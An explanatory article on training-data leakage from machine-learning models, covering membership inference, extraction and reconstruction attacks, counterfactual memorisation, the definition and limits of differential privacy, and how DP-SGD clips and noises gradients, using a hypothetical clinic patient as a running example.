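# Differential privacy against training-data leakage, and why it cannot remove an example from a trained model

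## Training-data leakage and the influence of one example

Training-data leakage occurs when a machine-learning model reveals information about individual examples in its training data, which may be photographs, emails, patient records or pages of a book. A model should learn what its examples have in common, such as how pneumonia looks on a chest X-ray. But its behaviour can also come to depend on the details of a single example, and people who query the model can sometimes recover those details.

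Two lines of research deal with this. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that, roughly, a training procedure would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one example had been missing. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove an example's effect from an already trained model.

Suppose a clinic trains a model on a million patient records, including Alice's. A year later, Alice asks the clinic to remove her record. The clinic can quickly delete it from the database, but removing its influence from the model is harder because of the way training works.

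### What training does with a record

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that fix the result are its parameters, also called weights, and large models have billions of them. Training starts from random values. The training program takes a small batch of examples, perhaps 32, and computes a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. It then computes the gradient of the loss: for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The program moves every parameter a small step the other way and takes the next batch. The method is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because chance decides which examples share a batch. For a single parameter w, the step is

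new w = old w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

where B is the number of examples in the batch, the g's are their gradients, and η is a small constant, the learning rate. Suppose w stands at 0.80, the gradients average 2 and η is 0.01. Then w becomes 0.78. If Alice's record is in the batch, its gradient is one of the 32 terms in the sum. Every other parameter moves at the same moment, and all of them move again at the next batch.

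So the finished model has no row for Alice. Discussing copyright in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain that the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the data, not stored items like those in a database.

A clinic with very good logs could not remove the influence of Alice's record by looking up the gradient it contributed and reversing that change. The program computed the next batch's gradients at w = 0.78, not at the value w would have had without Alice, so those gradients were slightly different, and so were the steps that followed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give this dependence of each update on all earlier ones as one reason why deletion from a model is hard. They also knew of no efficient way to measure how one training point affects the parameters of a complex network. Unless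 the clinic saved a copy of the model from before the program first used Alice's record, the most convincing remedy is to retrain from the start without that record.

### Membership inference, extraction and reconstruction

Alice's record could still leak from the model even though it has no separate place there. Attacks on models take several forms, including membership inference and data reconstruction, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists separately.

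Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in the training set. Suppose an insurer has Alice's blood results and wants to know whether a clinic trained its model on them. The insurer submits the results to the model and checks how confident the prediction is, since models are often slightly more confident on their training examples. To learn what confidence to expect, the insurer can train reference models on similar data, some with Alice's record and some without, and see which group the clinic's model resembles. The harm depends on who is in the training set. Membership reveals little if the model was trained on a million patients from a general clinic. But in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point to a model that predicts how well patients will respond to cancer immunotherapy, where membership reveals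 that a person has cancer.

Knolle and colleagues audited seven medical datasets, using 200 models for each, and scored the attack patient by patient. On average the attack did little better than guessing, but it was close to perfect for a small number of patients, so Alice could learn very little about her own exposure from a reassuring average. The risk was greater with larger models. On a collection of skin images, the share of patients open to near-perfect attack rose from zero to one in ten across the four networks compared.

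Extraction is an attack that makes a model output training text nearly or exactly word for word. An attacker might type the opening of a letter about Alice and get the rest of it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that extracted phone numbers and usernames from language models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which uses 100 tokens of known training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model is given the first 50 tokens, and the extraction succeeds if it outputs the other 50 exactly.

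In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from commercial models. They gave the models the opening of a novel, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also a poor proxy for a medical record, because so many copies and quotations of it are online.

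Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) report a result much closer to Alice's situation in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They continued training an openly available language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices, then prompted it with details an appointment reminder might contain: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the provider's name and the location of the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the output included a passage of at least 30 tokens copied from that patient's notes, and such outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes.

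The figure needs careful reading because 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as the standard list of symptoms that a patient does not have. The researchers also wanted an upper bound on the harm, so they left patients' names in the notes and trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then compared these patients with similar patients outside the training set. When the model was given appointment details, its outputs revealed sensitive diagnoses markedly more accurately for patients in the training set. When it was given only public facts such as age and occupation, there was no gap. A good part of the leak therefore came from training on those patients' notes rather than from guesses based on similar people.

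According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), extraction rises sharply once a text recurs often enough in the training data, though the threshold varies a good deal between models and even between training runs. Clinical notes often repeat text because doctors routinely copy it from one note into the next. In Ronaghi and colleagues' outputs, 37.5% of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes.

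Reconstruction is an attack that rebuilds an example, or the missing part of one, from what a model or a set of published statistics gives away, often with the help of facts that the attacker already has. The idea is older than language models. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker who gets enough sufficiently accurate answers to statistical questions about a private database can rebuild most of it, and differential privacy grew partly out of that result. In the clinic's case, the attacker might have the early years of Alice's record and use the model to fill in the later ones. (Where the model simply outputs the missing entries, reconstruction and extraction overlap.)

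Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, tested reconstruction on a model that generates patient histories as sequences of coded events. They gave it part of a real history and let it predict the next hundred codes. As the supplied part grew longer, accuracy approached 100% for patients in the training set but stayed low for other patients. They had deliberately overtrained the model on just 1,000 patients, so the experiment illustrates successful reconstruction but doesn't estimate how often it would work against a model trained on a million.

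### Memorisation as a difference between two kinds of model

A model can output a text it has not memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) searched for a suitable prompt and got the language model Llama 2 13B to output a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ends. Models can also complete short passages that were not in their training data, because some strings are easy to predict. Another model, OLMo 2 32B, completed ten-token endings from Wikipedia text outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from text inside it.

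*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. A good model should suggest tuberculosis from those symptoms. But if the model is told only that the patient has high blood pressure and knee pain, and it still suggests tuberculosis because the training data included this patient's diagnosis, it has leaked that diagnosis. The output is the same in both cases, but only in the first would the model have produced it without that patient's record.

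This suggests defining memorisation as a counterfactual. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, do so for models that assign labels to inputs. Let S be the training set, and let example i consist of an input x and its correct label y. Then

memorisation of i = Pr[model trained on S gives y for x] − Pr[model trained on S without i gives y for x]

The probabilities range over the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. If 90% of the models trained with Alice's record predicted her diagnosis correctly, and 85% of those trained without it did too, memorisation would be 0.05, because the other patients' records were nearly enough. If the second figure were 10%, memorisation would be 0.80.

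No one can determine this number from a single model. The clinic trained its model with Alice's record, so that model is one sample from the first group of models, and there is no sample from the second. Training one more model without her record would not be enough, because two runs on identical data end with different parameters, and a difference between two models might come from chance alone.

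The clinic would need many runs on each side. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating memorisation with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs for each example. At σ = 0.1, that is about 100 runs per example, or five million for a dataset of 50,000 examples and a hundred million for the clinic's million records.

They get round this by estimating an average over random subsets of the data instead of the exact value for the full dataset. They train a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. Any given example is in the training set of some models and absent from that of others, so the same models can be used to estimate memorisation for every example. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the examples had an estimated memorisation of 0.3 or more.

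Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to language models, measuring how accurately a model predicts the next token instead of the correct label. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. News reports of specific events tended to score fairly high. Template text with many near-duplicates scored low because removing one copy leaves the others. A sentence that appears in a dozen of Alice's notes could therefore be easy to extract even though no single note scores high.

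The same subtraction works for inputs other than the example itself, where it measures influence more widely, meaning how including one example, or one patient, changes a model's behaviour. In the companion study *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and compared their predictions on records from those patients' later visits, which no model had used in training. The average effect was small, but for some later records, having the patient's old data in the training set moved a predicted probability by more than 70 percentage points. When the researchers grouped the models at random instead of by whether they had trained on the patient, they found no significant differences. The predictions shifted towards the patient's earlier state of health. If Alice's old records are all healthy and she comes back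 with a new illness, a model trained on them is somewhat more likely to miss it. Alice therefore has a reason to want her influence removed even if nobody ever tries to extract her data.

Some kinds of evidence take less compute because they need only one model. Cooper and colleagues compare the probability that a model gives to a training text with the probabilities it gives to similar texts from outside the training data. If the training text's probability is far higher than all the others, it is unlikely to be high just because the text is easy to predict. A text that doesn't stand out in this comparison may still have influenced the model. A text can also stand out even if its probability is far too low for any attacker to extract it by repeated sampling. For books and the model Llama 3.1 70B, probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ could count as evidence of memorisation. A failed attack on the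 clinic's model would therefore be weak evidence that Alice's record had no influence on it.

Stibbe and colleagues attached a random label, A or B, to each patient's history before training, then checked which label the model favored. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, their overtrained model averaged 0.97 for patients in its training set and almost exactly 0 for other patients. Because the labels were random, general medical knowledge cannot explain the result. But the clinic would have had to add the labels before training, and the test measures how well the model memorized a label, which is not the same as how well it memorized Alice's diagnoses.

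### Limiting influence and removing it

The clinic can act on Alice's influence at two different times. During training, her record's gradient is still a separate list of numbers, one for each parameter, and the program can shrink it or mask it with noise before it changes the model. Differential privacy works at this stage by limiting how much any record can affect the model. The limit is the same for all million patients and is in place before any of them asks. To set it, the clinic doesn't need to know how large Alice's influence would otherwise have been.

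However, the cap also lowers accuracy. When Feldman and Zhang removed the highly memorised photographs from ImageNet's training data, accuracy fell by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% when they removed an equally large random set. Many of the memorised photographs were unusual for their class, and a model that cannot rely on single examples will do worse on unusual cases, such as patients with rare conditions.

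Once training is over, the clinic has only the parameters, and Alice's contribution is spread through all of them. Removing her influence means turning this model into one that training on the other 999,999 records could have produced. Limiting her influence does not by itself do that. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that private training still leaves every point with some contribution, because a model could not learn if no point contributed, whereas forgetting a point requires its contribution to be zero. The argument is sound if the demand is for complete erasure. It is weaker if Alice would accept a model that is provably close to one trained without her, in which case the size of the remaining influence matters a great deal.

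## What differential privacy guarantees

Like counterfactual memorisation, differential privacy compares distributions of models rather than two individual models. It compares how likely training is to produce each possible model when a person's record is in the data and when it is not.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed the definition for statistical databases, under the name ε-indistinguishability. In the form now usual in machine learning, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

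Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs.

For the clinic, M is the whole training procedure and its output is the finished model. D could be the million patient records and D′ the same records without Alice's. S is any collection of models, such as all those that output Alice's diagnosis when prompted with her name. The clinic chooses ε (epsilon), which is zero or more, and δ (delta), which is a very small probability. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, since e is about 2.718. If 1% of training runs without Alice's record would produce a model in S, then at most 1.105% plus δ of runs with her record would.

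The inequality has to hold for every neighbouring pair, in both orders, so including Alice can't make any outcome much more or less likely. It also has to hold for datasets the clinic will never have, however unusual the patients in them, so a procedure that protects typical patients well but exposes a few unusual ones fails. Because S can be any set of models, nobody has to guess which attack the insurer will try.

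The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M, which are the starting values, the make-up of the batches and any added noise. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) calls these choices coin flips. The datasets are fixed, and the guarantee does not depend on how patients came to the clinic or what an attacker already knows. A procedure without randomness produces any given model with probability 0 or 1. It can qualify only if it ignores the data, because multiplying a probability of 0 by e^ε cannot give 1.

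Definitions of "neighbouring" vary. In the 2006 paper, two databases are neighbours if they differ in one entry, as when another patient's record replaces Alice's. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) describes the common alternative, in which one dataset has an extra record, and notes that the choice changes distances between datasets by a factor of at most two. Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for removal may weaken to ε = 2 for replacement.

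The original definition had no δ. Vadhan interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure. For example, suppose the clinic publishes each record in full with probability δ and does nothing else. Removing Alice's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ, so this procedure satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would publish about ten patients' records. A sensible δ is therefore far below one divided by the number of records.

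The same example shows why the definition needs a ratio. If δ were the only allowance, the clinic would have to set it near or above one in a million for the model to learn anything from the data, and a δ that large already permits publishing somebody's record.

### Noise on a count

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) calls differential privacy "a definition, not an algorithm". Many procedures satisfy this definition, and one of the simplest is to compute an exact answer and add random noise. Suppose the clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain rare disease. Alice has the disease, so the count is 1,300 with her and 1,299 without her.

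The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the computation, which is the largest change in its result when one record comes or goes, over all possible datasets. A count has sensitivity 1, whether it covers fifty patients or a million. The total of all patients' hospital bills has no finite sensitivity, because a single bill could be of any size, unless the clinic first caps each bill. (DP-SGD does something similar to gradients.)

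The Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ is the sensitivity and ln the natural logarithm. For the clinic's count, take Δ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Then ln(125,000) is about 11.74, and σ is the square root of 23.47, or about 4.8. The clinic might publish 1,296 or 1,305. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 1,300, but it would ruin a count of 3.

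Suppose the published figure is 1,310. If Alice is in the data, the noise was +10, and if she is not, it was +11. On this bell curve +10 is about 1.56 times as likely as +11, so the figure is weak evidence that she is in the data. The ratio reaches e, or about 2.7, only when the figure is about 1,323 or more, which happens in roughly one run in a million. The allowance δ covers such runs. Even then the ratio is only a little above 2.7 and nobody's record appears in full, so the failures that δ allows are much milder with the Gaussian mechanism than with the procedure that publishes records at random.

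For a million patients, δ = 10⁻⁵ is still too large by the rule above. Lowering it a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, raises σ only from 4.8 to 6.1.

The textbook formula is proven only for ε below 1, where it gives more noise than necessary. For very large ε, it gives too little. Balle and Wang (2018) examined these limits in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* and derived an exact condition that works for every ε and is easy to solve by computer. For the clinic's count at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the condition gives a standard deviation of about 3.7, so 4.8 is safe.

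In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues used the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. With Laplace noise, the ratio never exceeds e^ε, so the guarantee needs no δ. Gaussian noise becomes attractive when the output is a long list of numbers, such as a gradient.

### What an attacker can gain

However elaborate the insurer's membership inference attack is, it ends in a yes or a no about Alice. Let S be the set of models for which the answer is yes. The attack's true positive rate is the probability of a yes when Alice's record was in the training set, or Pr[M(D) in S]. Its false positive rate is the probability of a yes when it was not, or Pr[M(D′) in S]. Putting these names into the definition gives the bound that Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) use in *That which we call private*:

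true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 2, e^ε is 7.39, so an insurer who accepts false positives 1% of the time can detect Alice's record at most 7.4% of the time, plus δ. This is a real restriction, since Knolle and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary models were close to perfect for some patients.

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so for an attack with a 1% false positive rate, the bound on the true positive rate is 2,981%. This rules nothing out, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) combines this bound with a second one, obtained by applying the definition to the attack's "no" answers, but at ε = 8 the second bound is 99.97%. The bounds are useful only against attacks with extremely few false positives. For example, an insurer who accepts one false positive in 100,000 can detect Alice's record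 at most 3% of the time.

The guarantee also limits how much seeing the model can change the insurer's belief that Alice's record was in the training set. When δ is zero, Bayes' rule implies that the odds rise by a factor of at most e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states this bound for any starting belief. An insurer who starts at 1% can reach at most 6.9% at ε = 2, but 97% at ε = 8.

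Counterfactual memorisation yields to the same substitution. Let S now be the set of models that predict Alice's diagnosis correctly, and write p_in and p_out for the probability of such a model with and without her record. Then

p_in ≤ e^ε × p_out + δ

If 10% of models trained without Alice's record get the diagnosis right, then at ε = 1 at most about 27% of models trained with it can, so memorisation is at most 0.17. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) gives the bound as memorisation ≤ (e^ε − 1) × p_out, which follows from subtracting p_out from both sides of the inequality and ignoring δ. Alice's record can therefore add less when models trained without it are rarely correct.

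Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that, when δ = 0, memorisation cannot exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), whatever the value of p_out. For example, no procedure with ε below about 2.2 can produce a memorisation of 0.80. They also construct a procedure that reaches the bound, so tightening it would require further assumptions. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), the same expression limits the gap between an attack's true and false positive rates. The two bounds are the same because each quantity is the probability of an event with Alice minus its probability without her.

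With δ small enough to ignore, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest belief in membership, starting from 50% | Highest memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 98% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.999 |

These are upper limits, and real attacks can fall far short of them. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier with a proven ε of 10. A basic membership attack detected 7.8% of its training examples at a false positive rate of 5%, which is possible even with a true ε as low as 0.45. An older method of analysis could prove only ε = 8,421 for the same model. Some of the gap therefore comes from loose proofs, and some may come from the weakness of the attack. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend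 Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) examines the same gap. A clinic that uses ε = 8 to hide membership is relying on attackers doing worse than the theory allows, which may be reasonable but isn't guaranteed.

Extraction differs from membership inference because a secret is usually much harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. Che and colleagues show that the protection depends on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the training record. Suppose Alice's record contains a random nine-digit insurance number. A blind guess succeeds once in a billion times. At ε = 8, a single guess based on the model succeeds at most 2,981 times in a billion, or about three in a million, plus δ, which would be the larger term at δ = 10⁻⁵. So a guarantee that barely limits membership inference can still prevent nearly all extraction of the number.

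The protection weakens as the secret gets easier to guess. A date of birth within a known century has about 36,500 possible values, so at ε = 8 the same calculation limits a single guess to an 8% chance of success. For a diagnosis with twenty equally likely values, the same ε gives no useful limit. Keeping the chance below 1% requires a secret with about 300,000 equally likely values.

Passing an audit gives weaker assurance than such a bound. Che and colleagues also built a language model that output a planted secret word for word in response to one special prompt. The usual audits, which examine how well the model predicts the secret text, found nothing. The bound covers that prompt too, because it is proved for every set S.

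### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Once the clinic has a differentially private model, nothing done to the model alone can weaken the guarantee. This property is called post-processing, and Vadhan proves it as follows. Suppose someone applies a function F to the model, which might involve sending it a million prompts, compressing it or training it further on public text. The result is in some set T exactly when the original model was in S, the set of all models that F maps into T. The definition already covers S, so the result has the same ε and δ.

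The theorem requires that F not use the private data again. If the clinic lets its model look up records in the patient database, the guarantee does not cover those lookups. It also does not cover further training on Alice's notes without differential privacy.

When the clinic does use the data again, composition bounds the total privacy loss. If it releases k results, each with parameters ε and δ, together they are at worst (kε, kδ)-differentially private. Twelve monthly counts at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 6, so someone has to track the total. Dwork and Roth describe a database that answers two questions: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Each question concerns a large group, but subtracting the answers reveals whether Mr X has the trait. Noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 on each answer would hide him, but not from an analyst who could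 ask both questions ten thousand times with fresh noise and average the answers, because the averages would be off by only about 0.05.

Adding up the ε values overstates the total privacy loss when there are many releases. Some noisy answers make Alice's presence seem more likely and others less likely, and these effects partly cancel. If the clinic accepts a slightly larger δ, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. Suppose the clinic publishes 100 counts with Gaussian noise and wants ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the whole set. If it divides ε and δ equally among the counts, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 570. If it instead treats the counts as one list, a standard deviation of about 48 is enough, because Alice changes each entry by at most 1 and so moves the list a straight-line distance of at most √100 = 10. Training a neural network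 takes thousands of steps that each use the data, so private training depends on careful accounting of this kind.

Group privacy extends the guarantee from one example to several. Suppose the same letter about Alice is in the training data five times, and each copy counts as one example. Removing the copies one at a time gives six datasets, each a neighbour of the next. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all five can change it by a factor of up to e^(5ε). At ε = 2, that is e^10, or about 22,000. A completion that appears once in 22,000 runs without the letter could be almost certain with all five copies.

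The additive term also grows, because each link's δ is multiplied by the factors of the links before it. For five copies at ε = 2, the term is about 3,400 × δ, or 3.4% when δ is 10⁻⁵. At seven copies it exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability.

Che and colleagues show that the usual conversion from ε to kε slightly overstates how much memorisation is possible. For five copies at ε = 2 and δ = 0, their formula lowers the cap from 0.9999 to about 0.996, which still guarantees Alice almost no protection. Counting all her documents as a single unit would help her much more, though hiding a larger unit takes more noise.

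Group privacy also explains why ε cannot be vanishingly small. Changing the clinic's data to an entirely different set of a million records takes a million replacements. If ε is 10⁻⁷ per replacement, a million replacements change any probability by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. The clinic would get nearly the same distribution of models from any million records, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the data. Dwork and colleagues use this argument to show that any useful statistic must leak some information.

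### Smoking, and secrets in other people's records

Dwork's standard example of a hard case is Mary, a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums. The study has left her worse off, and the insurer now knows more about her. But the insurer would have raised her premiums whether or not she had taken part. Under differential privacy, this harm does not count as a privacy loss, because it comes from the study's conclusion and not from her data.

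Vadhan compares what the insurer believes about Mary after the study with what it would have believed from the same result if the study had run without her record. With δ = 0, the two sets of beliefs differ by at most 2ε in the probability of any claim about the data, no matter what else the insurer knows, so the difference is at most 0.2 at ε = 0.1. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects to comparing the insurer's beliefs before and after the study, because that test treats every general finding as a violation, including the finding about smoking.

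Mary could fairly object that she cares about her premiums, not about which record raised them. Differential privacy cannot prevent the increase, but neither can deleting her record, since the study would reach the same finding without it. A rule that did protect her would have to suppress the finding, including the warning that might lead her to stop smoking. It is sensible for a guarantee about data to cover the effects of participating in a study and not the effects of its conclusions, though this is narrower than what many people mean by privacy. For example, a differentially private model may correctly infer Alice's illness from her symptoms if it could have learned to do so from other patients.

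A secret repeated across many records is harder to protect. Suppose Alice has a hereditary disease, and the records of her brother, her mother and two cousins all mention it under family history. Without Alice's own record, the model may still reveal her diagnosis, say with a probability of 60%. At ε = 1, adding her record may raise that to about 85%, because the probability of not revealing the diagnosis can fall by at most a factor of e, from 40% to 15%. The training procedure still satisfies the guarantee, even though the model reveals her diagnosis most of the time. Che and colleagues treat such related text as part of what the attacker could have known anyway. That is mathematically consistent, but Alice's diagnosis is a fact about her in particular, unlike the link between smoking and cancer.

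Group privacy still covers the five records together, but the strength of that protection depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor for all five is e^0.5, or 1.65, so the family's secret has real protection. At ε = 2, the factor is again 22,000. A small ε therefore protects against more than the influence of a single record, and a clinic that knows its records overlap has reason to choose a smaller ε.

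### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy aims to hide individuals, so, as Vadhan points out, it cannot serve an analysis meant to act on a particular person in the dataset, such as finding a candidate for a drug trial. Such an analysis would be far more likely to name Alice if her record were in the dataset than if it were not, and differential privacy limits the ratio between those probabilities. The clinic can train a private model on its records, but it cannot privately publish a list of the patients in those records who need a scan.

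The label "differentially private" also means little without the numbers. It applies at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 100, and to procedures that protect all of a patient's data or only one sentence of a note. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy does not support that promise at any ε above zero. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) partly to help organisations judge such claims. A buyer would need to know at least ε, δ, the privacy unit and which computations the guarantee covers. The buyer could not confirm the guarantee from a model's weights alone, because it is a property of the procedure that produced them.

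Finally, differential privacy limits what the output reveals but does not secure the training data. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the server that stores the data. The attacker can then read Alice's full record without querying the model.

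## How DP-SGD limits each example's influence

The clinic can hide Alice in a count because one patient changes a count by at most 1. Nobody has a comparable figure for a trained neural network, where each update depends on all the earlier ones. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) rejected adding noise only to the finished weights, because noise sized for the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness. They add noise during training instead, where each record enters the calculation at a known point, as one gradient in a sum.

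Their algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, and it remains the standard way to train neural networks with a privacy guarantee.

### One step of the algorithm

Before training, the clinic chooses an expected batch size L, a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier σ and the number of steps. With N records in the database, the program does the following at each step:

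1. It includes each record in the batch with probability q = L/N, independently of all the others.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss separately for every record in the batch.
3. It measures each gradient's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds C, it shrinks the whole gradient until the norm equals C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. For every parameter, it draws a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC and adds it to the sum.
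6. It divides the noisy sum by L and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

In the notation used earlier for ordinary training, the update is

new w = old w − η × (clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise) / L

where clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖), ‖g‖ is the norm, and B is the number of records that happened to enter the batch.

Adding Alice's record to the batch adds one vector of length at most C to the sum, so the sum's sensitivity is C, however rare her illness is and whatever the model has learned so far. (If neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement, the sensitivity is 2C, and the same guarantee requires twice the noise.) Here σ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to C, whereas in the example of the count it was the standard deviation itself. Everything done after the noise is added is post-processing, so the clinic can choose any learning rate, or use a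 more elaborate update rule, without weakening the guarantee.

The noise is proportional to C, so halving C also halves the noise and leaves ε unchanged. A smaller C is more private only if the noise stays the same size, although *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) describes a smaller C as more private. C does affect accuracy. A large C brings more noise, while a small C distorts the sum of the gradients by shrinking the largest ones most. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median gradient norm. That median comes from the private data, so using it weakens the privacy guarantee very slightly. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) reports a private median of 15.82 at ε = 0.1, compared with the non-private 15.73.

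### Four gradients

Suppose a batch contains four records whose gradients all point in the same direction, with norms 0.5, 1, 3 and 40. The largest is Alice's, perhaps because her illness is rare and the model's prediction for her is badly wrong. Without clipping, the sum has norm 44.5, and her record contributes 90% of it. Clipping each gradient to a maximum norm of C = 1 changes the norms to 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which reduces the sum to 3.5 and her share to 29%.

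With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along the gradients' direction, the noisy sum varies around 3.5 if Alice's record is in the batch and around 2.5 if it is not. Suppose the sum is 3.2. That value is only about 1.2 times as likely with her record as without it, so even someone who knows the other three gradients exactly learns little about whether hers was included. The program then divides the sum by 4 and takes a step of 0.8 times the learning rate.

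The example also shows why private training needs large batches. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 badly distorts a sum of 3.5. In a batch of 4,096, which Yu and colleagues used for one of their models, the sum of the clipped gradients can be as large as 4,096, while the noise stays the same. But every parameter has its own noise, so in a model with a million parameters the noise vector has a length of about 1,000, which is not negligible even with a batch of 4,096.

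Each part of the step has a purpose, which becomes clear when it is missing:

- **Without clipping,** Alice moves the sum by 40, and the next patient might move it by 400. The sensitivity has no limit, so no amount of noise is enough.
- **Clipping the average instead of each gradient** is common in ordinary training, but it protects poorly. The other three gradients average 1.5, which clipping reduces to 1. If Alice's gradient points the opposite way, the average of all four is about −8.9, which clipping turns into −1. She has moved the result by 2. When the program clips each gradient first, she can move the average by at most 1/4, so an eighth of the noise is enough.
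- **Without noise,** someone who knows the other three gradients subtracts 2.5 from the sum and obtains Alice's clipped gradient exactly.
- **Dividing by the actual batch size** lets Alice's presence change the weight of every other gradient, and the size of the noise as well. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, therefore specify the expected size, as Abadi and colleagues did. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that versions of the algorithm differ in how they scale the sum.

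If the batches are not random, the guarantee survives but is much weaker.

### Why random batches strengthen the guarantee

Suppose that one step would be (ε, δ)-differentially private if Alice's record were certain to be in the batch. With random sampling, her record is absent with probability 1 − q, and in that case the step has exactly the distribution it would have had if the clinic had never held her record. With probability q her record is present, and any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely, plus δ. Averaging the two cases gives a new guarantee:

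ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ

For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, ε′ is about 0.017. Sampling multiplies ε by roughly q when ε is small, but reduces it much less when ε is large. A step with σ = 1 has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a record that is certain to be in the batch. Sampling at q = 0.01 reduces that to about 0.58, which is less than an eightfold reduction, compared with nearly sixtyfold for ε = 1. Very low noise therefore weakens each step's privacy guarantee and also limits how much sampling can improve it.

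The calculation assumes that the list of records in each batch stays secret. If the clinic published these lists, an attacker could focus on the steps that used Alice's record.

### How an accountant adds up the privacy loss

Software called a privacy accountant tracks the combined effect of all the steps. It works with the ratio of an outcome's probability with Alice's record to its probability without it. The logarithm of this ratio is the privacy loss. In the earlier example, a published count of 1,310 was 1.56 times as likely with Alice in the data, which is a privacy loss of 0.45.

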